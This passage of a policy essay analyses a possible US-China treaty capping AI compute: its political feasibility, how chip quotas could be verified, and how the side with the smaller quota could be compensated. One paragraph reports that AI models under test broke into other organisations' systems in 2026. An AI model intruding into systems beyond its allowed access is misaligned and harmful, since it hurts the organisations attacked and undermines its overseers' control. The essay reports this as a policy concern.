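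Other opponents object to limits of any kind. R Street cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a warning, because the other powers had spent years designing their fleets around its limits when Japan left. Dodge and Hochberg call AI a general-purpose capability that governments cannot count and cap like weapons. They want the United States to deny China chips without negotiating. The latest US restrictions, announced three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, are closer to their advice than to any quota.

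### Fear after the summer of 2026

Fear of AI itself is the best hope for changing American minds. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

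The government has also restricted the most advanced American models, through what the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes as a secret system that in effect licenses them. Officials used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of another. Chinese models with downloadable weights are exempt. An administration that opposes regulation has therefore restricted American companies more than their Chinese rivals, which is stronger evidence of real concern than public statements would be.

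It is less clear what the officials fear. If they think AI could escape human control, they have a reason to want limits on everyone. If they mainly fear that China or criminals will get American hacking tools, a larger American lead would look safer. The use of export controls suggests they have at least some of the second fear.

Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress sees a possible opening, since a Chinese offer to slow down would remove his stated objection. But Bessent has also called the American lead vital, and a Chinese offer of parity would not remove that second objection.

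Even people who want the American and Chinese governments to slow AI down aren't asking for equal compute. The Center for American Progress proposed a hotline, a shared definition of a serious threat, a working group, open publication of safety research and a joint statement by Trump and Xi. Both parties could accept most of these proposals without giving up any chips.

In the bargaining model adapted earlier from Gan, the United States accepted parity only if it put the risk of catastrophe from racing at about 33% or more. A treaty would require 67 senators to be that worried. If 60 senators put the risk at 35% and the other 40 put it at 15%, Congress might approve parity as an executive agreement, but the Senate would reject it as a treaty.

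Parity therefore looks unsellable for now. A temporary 5 to 3 ratio would be easier to sell, especially if a president with a hawkish reputation presented it as a guaranteed American lead. Its terms could follow SALT I, which lasted five years and stated that its limits would not prejudice later negotiations. The Senate still soon demanded equality in the next agreement, and China would probably demand it too.

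A serious accident could change this quickly, but the change might not last. One historian of SALT II, whom Kreps and colleagues quote, believed the Senate would have ratified it in mid or late August 1979. By January, after a dispute about Soviet troops in Cuba and the invasion of Afghanistan, it had no chance. An AI disaster might give a compute treaty a few months of similar support, which would be too little time to negotiate one from scratch.

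## Checking an unequal quota

Even if a frightened Senate ratified a treaty, each government would need a way to check whether the other was keeping to its quota. If the quotas were unequal, the two sides would want different things from the inspectors. China, with fewer chips, would have more to fear from American cheating than the United States would from Chinese cheating. It might also lose more by letting Americans see what it has.

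### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals keep paying for weapons when a limit would save both of them money. The two political scientists think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, can't fully explain this, because a state can always let the other side inspect. But inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

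An arms agreement therefore has to let monitors see enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but not so much that their own government would gain more from using that information in a war or an arms race than from keeping the deal.

Coe and Vaynman put the first requirement into a formula. In each round, a state can try to arm in secret at a cost of *k*. Its attempt succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and success is worth *g* more to the state than being caught and punished. Monitors detect a failed attempt with probability τ (tau), while a successful one soon becomes obvious. *S* is the total benefit that the deal creates, which is the most the state can lose by cheating. Ignoring the discounting of future benefits, a deal can hold only if

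[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*g* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 10, *g* is 40 and *k* is 1. Monitors then need to detect at least 22% of failed attempts if a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success per round, and at least 63% if the chance is 20%. If monitoring good enough to detect more than half would expose the state to attack, the deal could work at a 10% chance of success, with a detection rate between 22% and 50%, but no level of monitoring would make it work at 20%. Fast AI progress could have the same effect as a higher chance of success, because a secret project would yield its benefits sooner.

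If being monitored did the state no harm, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could let monitors see everything. Gan's model leaves out the harm from being monitored.

### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security, including his palaces. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. So a weak state may refuse inspections even when it is complying.

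The second case covers the years between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty worked without inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors, since factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making military aircraft. France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have exposed how little war material it had in stock, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

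During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once each side could count the other's missiles by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, however, needed inspectors because those missiles moved around on trucks. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled on a narrower system, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

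The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes them important, but it doesn't mean that the problem of inspections caused all of that spending. Officials can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse inspections. By 1987 Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

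The largest data centres are as hard to hide as the shipyards that build battleships, so satellites might be enough to police a limit on them. Chips are more like aircraft because they are small, and the same chip can serve customers one day and do military research the next. A quota on a country's total stock of chips would require someone to count them inside buildings.

### The same 5% on both sides

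Suppose a treaty allows one state 10 million chips and the other 2 million, and each has undeclared chips equal to 5% of its quota. The larger state's 500,000 undeclared chips equal 25% of the smaller state's quota, while the smaller state's 100,000 equal 1% of the larger state's quota. The table shows how these percentages change with the ratio between the quotas.

| Quota ratio | Larger state's hidden 5%, as a share of the smaller quota | Smaller state's hidden 5%, as a share of the larger quota |
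|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 1 | 25% | 1% |
| 5 to 3 | 8.3% | 3% |
| Parity | 5% | 5% |

Suppose one state's quota is five times the other's, and neither will tolerate its rival hiding chips worth more than 5% of the quota it holds itself. The most that could be hidden would then be 1% of the larger quota but 25% of the smaller one. A treaty that applied the same accuracy standard to both states would therefore give the smaller one much less protection.

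However, if either state hid chips equal to 5% of its quota, the overall ratio would change by about the same proportion. A ratio of 5 to 1 would become 5.25 to 1 if only the larger state cheated and 4.76 to 1 if only the smaller one did. A government that cared only about the ratio of total compute would have no reason to watch the larger state more closely.

It would have a reason if the treaty also restricted what declared chips could do, as MIRI's ceiling on training would. Only hidden chips could then do the forbidden work, and the larger state's secret project would have five times as many as the smaller state's. By Gan's square-root rule, it would do research 2.2 times as fast. The larger state could also respond to cheating more easily, since it could use 10 million declared chips against a secret project of 100,000, while the smaller state would have 2 million to use against 500,000.

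China would thus want stricter checks on the United States than the United States needed on China. Yet China may depend more on deliberate secrecy about the size or location of its forces or compute. If the United States had 100 equally large data centres and China had 20, sabotaging ten in each country would disable a tenth of American compute and half of China's. An accurate list of sites would therefore be more dangerous to China, which has also long relied on secrecy to protect its smaller nuclear force.

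Secrecy protects data centres less well than it protects missiles on trucks. Satellite images have helped outsiders assess Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. China can still hide how many chips it has, how good they are and where they came from. Like Britain in the 1930s, it might not want a rival to learn that it has less than the rival thinks. Washington might be reassured to learn this, or it might conclude that it could win the race and no longer needed a treaty.

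### What inspectors could count

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. Each state would first declare its chips, their owners and their locations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that countries could set up a registry of this information in under a year. They would track chips rather than data centres, because most data centres do little AI work and some run classified government networks.

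Inspectors would then compare the declarations with other evidence. New chips are the easiest to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for AI treaties and judged that tracking chips from the factory was technically feasible. They were much less confident about finding undeclared chips that a state already had. Satellites can find most data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones are much harder. If a state deliberately hid a site, it might escape notice even with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is 5% of a quota of 2 million.

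*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates several methods for checking where exported chips end up. One measures signal delay by having a trusted server contact a chip and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The table combines the paper's ratings with those of the other surveys.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
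|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a registry | What a state says it has | Under a year | Low, apart from locations |
| Export and shipping documents | Who received which chips | In use, but weak alone | Low |
| Tracking from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible if chipmakers cooperate | Moderate |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use | None on the ground |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Feasible if utilities cooperate | Moderate |
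| Inspections on site | Chip numbers and serial numbers | In use and effective | High |
| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | One year to at least two | Low |
| Monitoring devices in data centres | What the chips are doing | Several years | Low, if both sides trust them |

The two surveys differ on when signal delay could be ready because they consider different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to catch smugglers and think the method could be ready in about a year. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that versions secure against a government willing to spend billions of dollars were at least two years away. A compute treaty would need the harder standard. China would also have to trust reports from chips that American companies designed.

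Checking how countries use their chips will take longer. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on the computations run inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their scheme would require monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility that both sides had checked. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how even a military data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short statements of compliance. Such hardware would reveal nothing about data centres that didn't have it.

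Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could therefore start checking a quota soon if they let inspectors in, but they would have to accept the most intrusive methods first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early and closing its gaps once governments are willing. Even that can be slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years after its founding to agree on model terms for inspections, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

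### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on finding almost every chip. The two governments would trace existing chips through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Astral Codex Ten says the project estimates this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and adds that the monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop.

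Public evidence falls well short of that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings for just 15%, though it was looking only for large sites. Governments could demand records that outside researchers never see, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips, or about 5%, to remain unaccounted for. Plan A's estimate would leave only about 300,000. Chips smuggled into China may be the hardest to trace, because the original seller's records may not show who has them now.

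It also matters whether the 1.5% is a share of all existing chips or of China's alone, since Astral Codex Ten applies it to both. If China had 8% of the world's compute before the deal, as Forethought assumes, and hid 1.5% of the total, it would be hiding almost a fifth of its own compute. If the United States hid the same amount, it would be hiding only about 2% of its own, but China would face a secret project almost a fifth the size of its own stock.

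Plan A calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to produce runaway AI progress. That should reassure a government that mainly fears superintelligence, but it would reassure a government less if it fears that a few hundred thousand chips could be used for ordinary military research.

Friedman objects that the system would still require the two governments to trust each other. They would have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and each other's promises not to use inspections for spying. Friedman also notes that, by the project's own assessment, some of the core work, including physical inspections and reliable reporting, is behind schedule or hasn't begun. The plan allows about three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

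Inspectors can compare declarations with factory records, electricity use and what they see on site, so neither government has to trust any one source completely. The stronger objection is that the methods for these comparisons may not be ready when the treaty starts, and chips missed in the first count may never be found.

### Who would inspect whom

Because most AI chips are in the United States, most inspections would probably happen there. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's chips, and China threatens war if American development continues. To avoid war, the two countries make a "mostly one-directional agreement" in which China checks that the United States is moving slowly. In return, China might receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

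A rule that applies equally to both states could still lead to more inspections for the one with more chips. If a treaty required one inspection a year for every 100,000 chips, a state with 10 million chips would receive 100 inspections a year and a state with 2 million would receive 20.

Washington would have some reasons to tolerate Chinese inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm in an open society, where civilian companies own the sites and the press already reports on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Chinese inspectors could then do this without seeing an American company's models or methods.

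But Washington would learn nothing about China from inspections of American data centres. During the Cold War, American officials wanted inspections because they believed their country's openness already gave Moscow an advantage. They would have the same complaint about Beijing. In the hypothetical future, the United States accepts one-sided inspection only under threat of war. Without such a threat, it would probably insist on inspecting China in return, especially the chip industry.

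Washington can learn a lot about China's foreign chips from the companies that sold them, but it has no such source for chips that China makes. The estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 600,000 chips, which is 30% of a quota of 2 million, compared with 5% in the earlier example.

China would have good reason to refuse inspections of its chip factories. Inspectors could learn how many of a factory's chips work and which foreign machines and materials it depends on, and American officials could use that information to design better export controls. Friedman also doubts that China's political system is suited to independent audits or to honest disclosure of military-related work. But China already accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't object to all foreign inspectors in its industry.

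As a compromise modeled on the missile sensor of 1987, monitors could count finished chips as they left the factory or packaging plant, without going inside. That would give Washington the number it needed for a quota while hiding most of the information it would want for export controls. It would still reveal China's total output, which Beijing may consider its most sensitive secret. If so, Beijing could not accept any chip quota that Washington could verify.

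A neutral agency could inspect both countries and report only whether each was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the problem in principle, but both governments would have to believe that the agency was impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't joined it. China would have grounds for doubt, because American spies worked within the UN teams that inspected Iraq's weapons programs in the 1990s.

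### Better instruments and bad intentions

Better technology does more to ease a government's doubts about its rival's chip count than its doubts about the rival's intentions. More secure chips would make location reports harder to fake, and better sensors would find smaller sites. Technology can also limit what an inspector learns, as the missile sensor did, so a state that suspects its rival of wanting to exploit inspections might still accept them.

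No instrument can show whether a government will expel the inspectors next year and race openly, or how it will respond when it catches the other side cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their aims. More accurate chip counts would make violations harder to deny, but they would not address either concern.

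Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the technical questions matter. Political change can create that openness. Jane Vaynman has since published a book on how leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Verification research is still worth doing before such a change, because some of the methods need several years and an opportunity might not last that long.

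In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival's intentions wouldn't matter if monitoring were perfect and harmless, because a state that immediately caught the other cheating would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This wouldn't hold for every compute quota. If the United States cut from 100 units to 40 and immediately caught China cheating, it would still be 60 units short. A freeze would avoid that danger, but China has little reason to accept one.

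## Compensating the side with the smaller quota

Even if inspectors could count every chip, one government might still prefer racing to the best ratio on offer. The other government could then offer something besides compute. It could make a side payment, which is a benefit given in return for accepting worse terms on the main issue. It could also propose issue linkage, which joins two separate disputes in one deal so that each side gives way where it cares less. In 1922, for example, Japan accepted a smaller naval quota along with a freeze on American bases in the western Pacific.

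### Moving value and creating it

In the bargaining model adapted from Gan, a payment lowers the share of control that the recipient needs to accept a deal and raises the payer's by the same amount. In the low-risk case, the United States expects to win 0.9 of the control in a race and China expects 0.5. To accept a deal, the United States needs at least 0.85 and China at least 0.46, or 1.3 in total. If the United States gives China a benefit worth 0.18, on a scale where survival is worth 1, China needs only 0.41 but the United States needs 0.90, so the total is still 1.3. If both governments value control and the payment alike, no payment can make a deal possible if it wasn't already.

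A payment can, however, change which deal the two sides sign. If both expect a race to give the United States 80% of the control, they would accept compute ratios between roughly 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 without payment. The table shows the payments needed for them to agree on other ratios.

| Ratio | Who needs compensation | Payments that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | China | 0.26 to 0.58 |
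| 4 to 1 | Neither | None needed |
| 5 to 3 | United States | 0.45 to 0.77 |
| Parity | United States | 0.90 to 1.22 |

Sometimes the government with the larger quota is the one that needs compensation. If the United States got five units of compute for every three China got, China would have to compensate it for giving up most of its lead.

Linkage can do more than a payment because it can create value. In the first case, suppose the United States loses 0.3 from a concession worth 0.9 to China, and China loses 0.2 from one worth 0.7 to the United States. The minimum shares then fall to about 0.74 and 0.26. These add up to about 1, so the two governments could just reach a deal at a ratio of a little under 3 to 1.

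Those two concessions create 1.1 of value, more than survival is worth in the model. It's hard to believe that tariffs or chip sales could be worth that much. Linkage looks more useful for closing small gaps. In the earlier example, where senators needed 0.85 and China would concede only 0.84, concessions that created slightly more than 0.03 of value would be enough.

Some forms of compensation make the treaty itself more valuable. Gan considers an agreement under which the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In an illustrative case, this lowers the treaty's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% and extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The same reduction in risk would lower the total above from 1.3 to 1.24, closing about a fifth of the gap. Sharing American safety methods with China would therefore be good compensation, as long as they didn't also help it build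 more capable models.

### Evidence from farm trade and alliances

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known issue linkages were attempts to use strength on one issue to win on another. They argued that linkage can also work like ordinary trade and benefit both sides. Threatening tighter chip controls unless China accepts a quota would be coercive linkage, while offering to relax the controls if it signs would be an exchange.

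Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, tested whether linking farm trade to other issues made Japan and the European Union more likely to meet American demands to open their farm markets. Governments rarely give way on this subject. The data cover 267 cases from 1970 to 1999, with each product in a negotiation counted separately. Davis scored linkage from 0, for talks about farming alone, to 3, for cases such as those in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, where governments had to accept or reject a single package. Other things being equal, the strongest linkage raised the predicted chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in Europe. The strongest threats raised it by 38 points in Japan and had no significant effect in Europe.

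Linking sectors in trade talks worked by giving other industries a reason to lobby. When the head of the world trade body proposed in December 1991 to settle all sectors in one deal, Japan's export association endorsed the plan at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Two years later Japan ended its ban on rice imports. At a 1998 meeting where the sectors were less closely linked, Japanese business said little and the government refused even a small concession on fish.

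Many of the strongly linked cases come from the Uruguay Round, so other features of that round may explain part of the effect. Japan and most of Europe were also American allies bargaining over money. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, adds that institutions make a linkage more credible. Washington and Beijing have no institution that could tie a quota to a trade deal as firmly.

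Military alliances are closer to the subject. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compared successful and failed alliance negotiations in Europe from 1860 to 1945 and found that trade offers substantially raised the chance of agreement. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points, or at most 23 if historians failed to record some offers made in failed talks. Before 1860, when European governments valued trade deals less, such offers seem to have made agreement less likely. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945 included a trade offer, so none of these figures is very reliable.

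Linking a compute deal to another issue can also help enforce it. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, governments can use spare enforcement power on one issue to support another if the issues are separable. For example, a trade agreement that both countries badly wanted to keep could discourage cheating on a quota. But linking issues that complement each other makes cooperation harder.

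### What each government could offer

A benefit that the giver can withdraw helps to enforce the treaty, but the recipient will worry about losing it. Permanent benefits are easier to trust but give no leverage afterwards. Compensating China for a smaller compute quota also poses an unusual problem because much of what it wants would increase its compute.

| Offer | Who gains | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it turn into compute? |
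|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for China | Chinese AI firms, American chipmakers | Only future sales | Yes, at once |
| Chipmaking equipment for China | Chinese chipmakers, foreign suppliers | Only parts and servicing | Yes, within years |
| Older American models for China | Chinese users and researchers | Cloud access yes, copies no | No, but copies help research |
| Shared AI research | Mostly China | No | No, but each chip achieves more |
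| A share of American AI revenue | China's government | Yes | Only if China may buy more chips |
| Lower American tariffs | Chinese exporters, American buyers | Yes | No |
| Security assurances for China | China's nuclear forces | Yes, perhaps secretly | No |
| Inspection rights for Washington | American intelligence agencies | Yes, by expelling inspectors | No |
| Limits where China is ahead | American forces or firms | Yes, over years | No |
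| Rare-earth guarantees for Washington | American manufacturers | Yes, at once | Slightly, through hardware supply |

American chip sales could help China fill a generous quota, but they couldn't compensate it for a small one. Under a freeze, China would have no room for more chips, so permission to buy them would be worth little. If the treaty didn't count imported chips toward the quota, they would undo it. Under a 5 to 3 ratio, China could increase its compute sixfold, but Huawei would need more than 11 years to supply the chips at its 2026 rate. American chips could fill the quota much sooner. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C.

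Chipmaking equipment would give China a supply of chips that Washington couldn't easily cut off, so China would value it more and Washington would be less willing to sell it. Relaxing export controls could also complicate inspections. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls keep compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate in checking it. Relaxing them for China alone would add little difficulty, since China would have to cooperate anyway.

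Older American models would be worth little to a country whose own models are only months behind. Newer ones would be worth more, but Washington couldn't recall copies once it had shared them. It could instead offer cloud access, which it could cut off at any time, but McGuire accuses China of using "distillation attacks", which copy a model's abilities from its answers.

Plan A would share research with China, which would let China do more with the same number of chips. A quota on chips would stay in place but would restrain China less.

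Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Plan A also limits the growth of compute through a cap-and-trade system, whose proceeds fund a dividend to citizens. If states could lease quotas to each other, a treaty could give each country 60 units and let the United States lease 40 of China's. American firms would keep their 100 units. China would have 20, twice what it has now, as well as formal equality and income from the lease. However, the United States would have to shut down 40 units if China refused to renew the lease.

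Security assurances, such as a limit on missile defence or a promise not to use AI to hunt Chinese submarines, can't be turned into compute. But the submarine promise would be hard to check, and Washington has so far refused to limit missile defence.

Inspection rights in China would be weak compensation to the United States for giving up its lead, because it would need them under almost any quota. A limit on China's medium-range missiles would be stronger, because American forces and allies in Asia would gain directly. A guaranteed supply of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic devices, would also be stronger, because China refines most of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2025. Beijing could suddenly break a supply guarantee, so Washington might prefer a large stockpile delivered in advance. Beijing might similarly prefer delivered chips to a promise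 of future supply.

### Reactors, fuel oil and refrigerants

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States offered North Korea compensation for limiting its nuclear program. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and let inspectors monitor them. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and progress towards normal relations. It also promised two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making plutonium for weapons, by a target date of 2003.

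Negotiators chose these forms of compensation partly because they would be hard to put to military use, since heavy oil can run a power station but not a tank. Oil shipments were also easy to stop, and the reactors were supposed to arrive only as North Korea met its obligations. But the oil often came late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and construction of the reactors fell years behind.

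In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nobody ever finished the reactors. Stopping the oil punished the violation but also removed a reason for North Korea to keep its plutonium freeze, which had held for eight years. A Chinese government that accepted a smaller quota in return for American deliveries would also have to worry that Congress might obstruct them, and Washington would have to worry about a secret Chinese project using uncounted compute.

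The Non-Proliferation Treaty compensates states that give up nuclear weapons by recognising their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calling on others to share it. But recipients can use civilian help for military purposes. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The line between civilian and military use is even less clear for chips, but Scher and Thiergart describe something like a light-water reactor for AI. For example, chips could be connected in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group but only slow connections to the outside. They could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. The United States could offer China such chips on top of its quota for training. China would gain AI workers without gaining much ability to train larger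 models, though a government that feared those workers would object. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody rewired the chips.

The Montreal Protocol's fund is the most successful of these precedents. In 1990 the parties agreed to raise $160 million over three years for developing countries, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. They were thinking mainly of China and India, and both joined. The fund pays the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, project by project, so a factory can claim the cost of new equipment. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee. The protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay out.

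The money paid for substitutes, which reduced the use of the harmful chemicals. Compute has no substitute of that kind, and nobody can calculate how much money would make up for lost rank or military power. A fund could more easily cover the costs of complying, such as monitoring equipment and secure data centres. That would remove one objection to inspections but do little to compensate China for a smaller quota.

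### The chips China was slow to buy

China has tried to link AI safety to chips since the 2024 Geneva talks, when the United States sent technical experts and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. But China may also have been saying what it would want in return for an agreement, since export controls are the US policy it most wants changed.

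The United States and China held their September 2026 AI dialogue within their trade talks, which linked AI and trade more closely. Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Neither government has announced that it traded chips or tariffs for any commitment on AI.

China's response to the H200 makes it less clear that it would pay for chip access. Reports in April described more than 2 million orders, but Bessent later complained that there were few. Both could be true if Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government discouraged them from buying.

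Beijing could have several reasons for its reluctance to buy American chips. It may want to save the Chinese market for Huawei, in which case Washington is offering something Beijing doesn't much want. It may fear that Washington will stop sales again once Chinese companies depend on them, in which case a large delivery in advance would be worth more than a permanent right to buy. Or it may be holding out for newer chips, an explanation that would be more likely if China eagerly bought a better chip on similar terms.

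The episode was also a poor test of linkage, because Trump asked for 25% of the revenue in return, rather than a limit on Chinese AI. If access to chips could ever help persuade China to accept a quota, allowing their sale for money left Washington with less to offer.

### Separate talks or one bargain

McGuire wants safety talks to exclude export controls. In his view, trading the controls away would help China catch up and leave the United States hoping Beijing would keep its promises. He compares such a trade to helping the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons. Washington couldn't take back the chips or the models trained on them if China broke the deal.

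Linkage could also delay measures that both countries want anyway. If Beijing learned that Washington would give something in return for an accident hotline, it would have a reason to withhold its agreement. Neither country is known to have received anything in return for the 2024 commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military area where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The November 2026 understanding on human control of military AI suggests he was too pessimistic, though its terms are vague.

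Safety talks can be worth having on their own. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Adding chip sales or tariffs to the agenda would involve more people with a reason to stop the talks.

A quota, however, would require China to give up far more than a hotline would. Unless China feared the race a great deal, it would have little reason to accept a small quota without something in return. McGuire doesn't really avoid linkage either, because his policy of maximum pressure would use export controls to make China want limits. Davis gives some support to using pressure in this way. The predicted chance that Japan would make major concessions under a specific American threat was 15% when its ruling party held 40% of seats, but 74% when it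 held 60%. Xi's hold on power is at least as secure, but Japan relied on the United States for its defence, whereas China would be under pressure from its main rival.

The two governments could keep accident warnings and the exchange of testing methods outside the bargain, and link other issues only to the quota. Washington could release chips in small batches as inspectors confirmed compliance, counting each batch towards China's quota. If deliveries stopped, China would lose future growth, while the United States would lose only the chips it had already sent. Beijing would probably ask for a similar arrangement for rare earths, sending them in batches for as long as the chips kept arriving.
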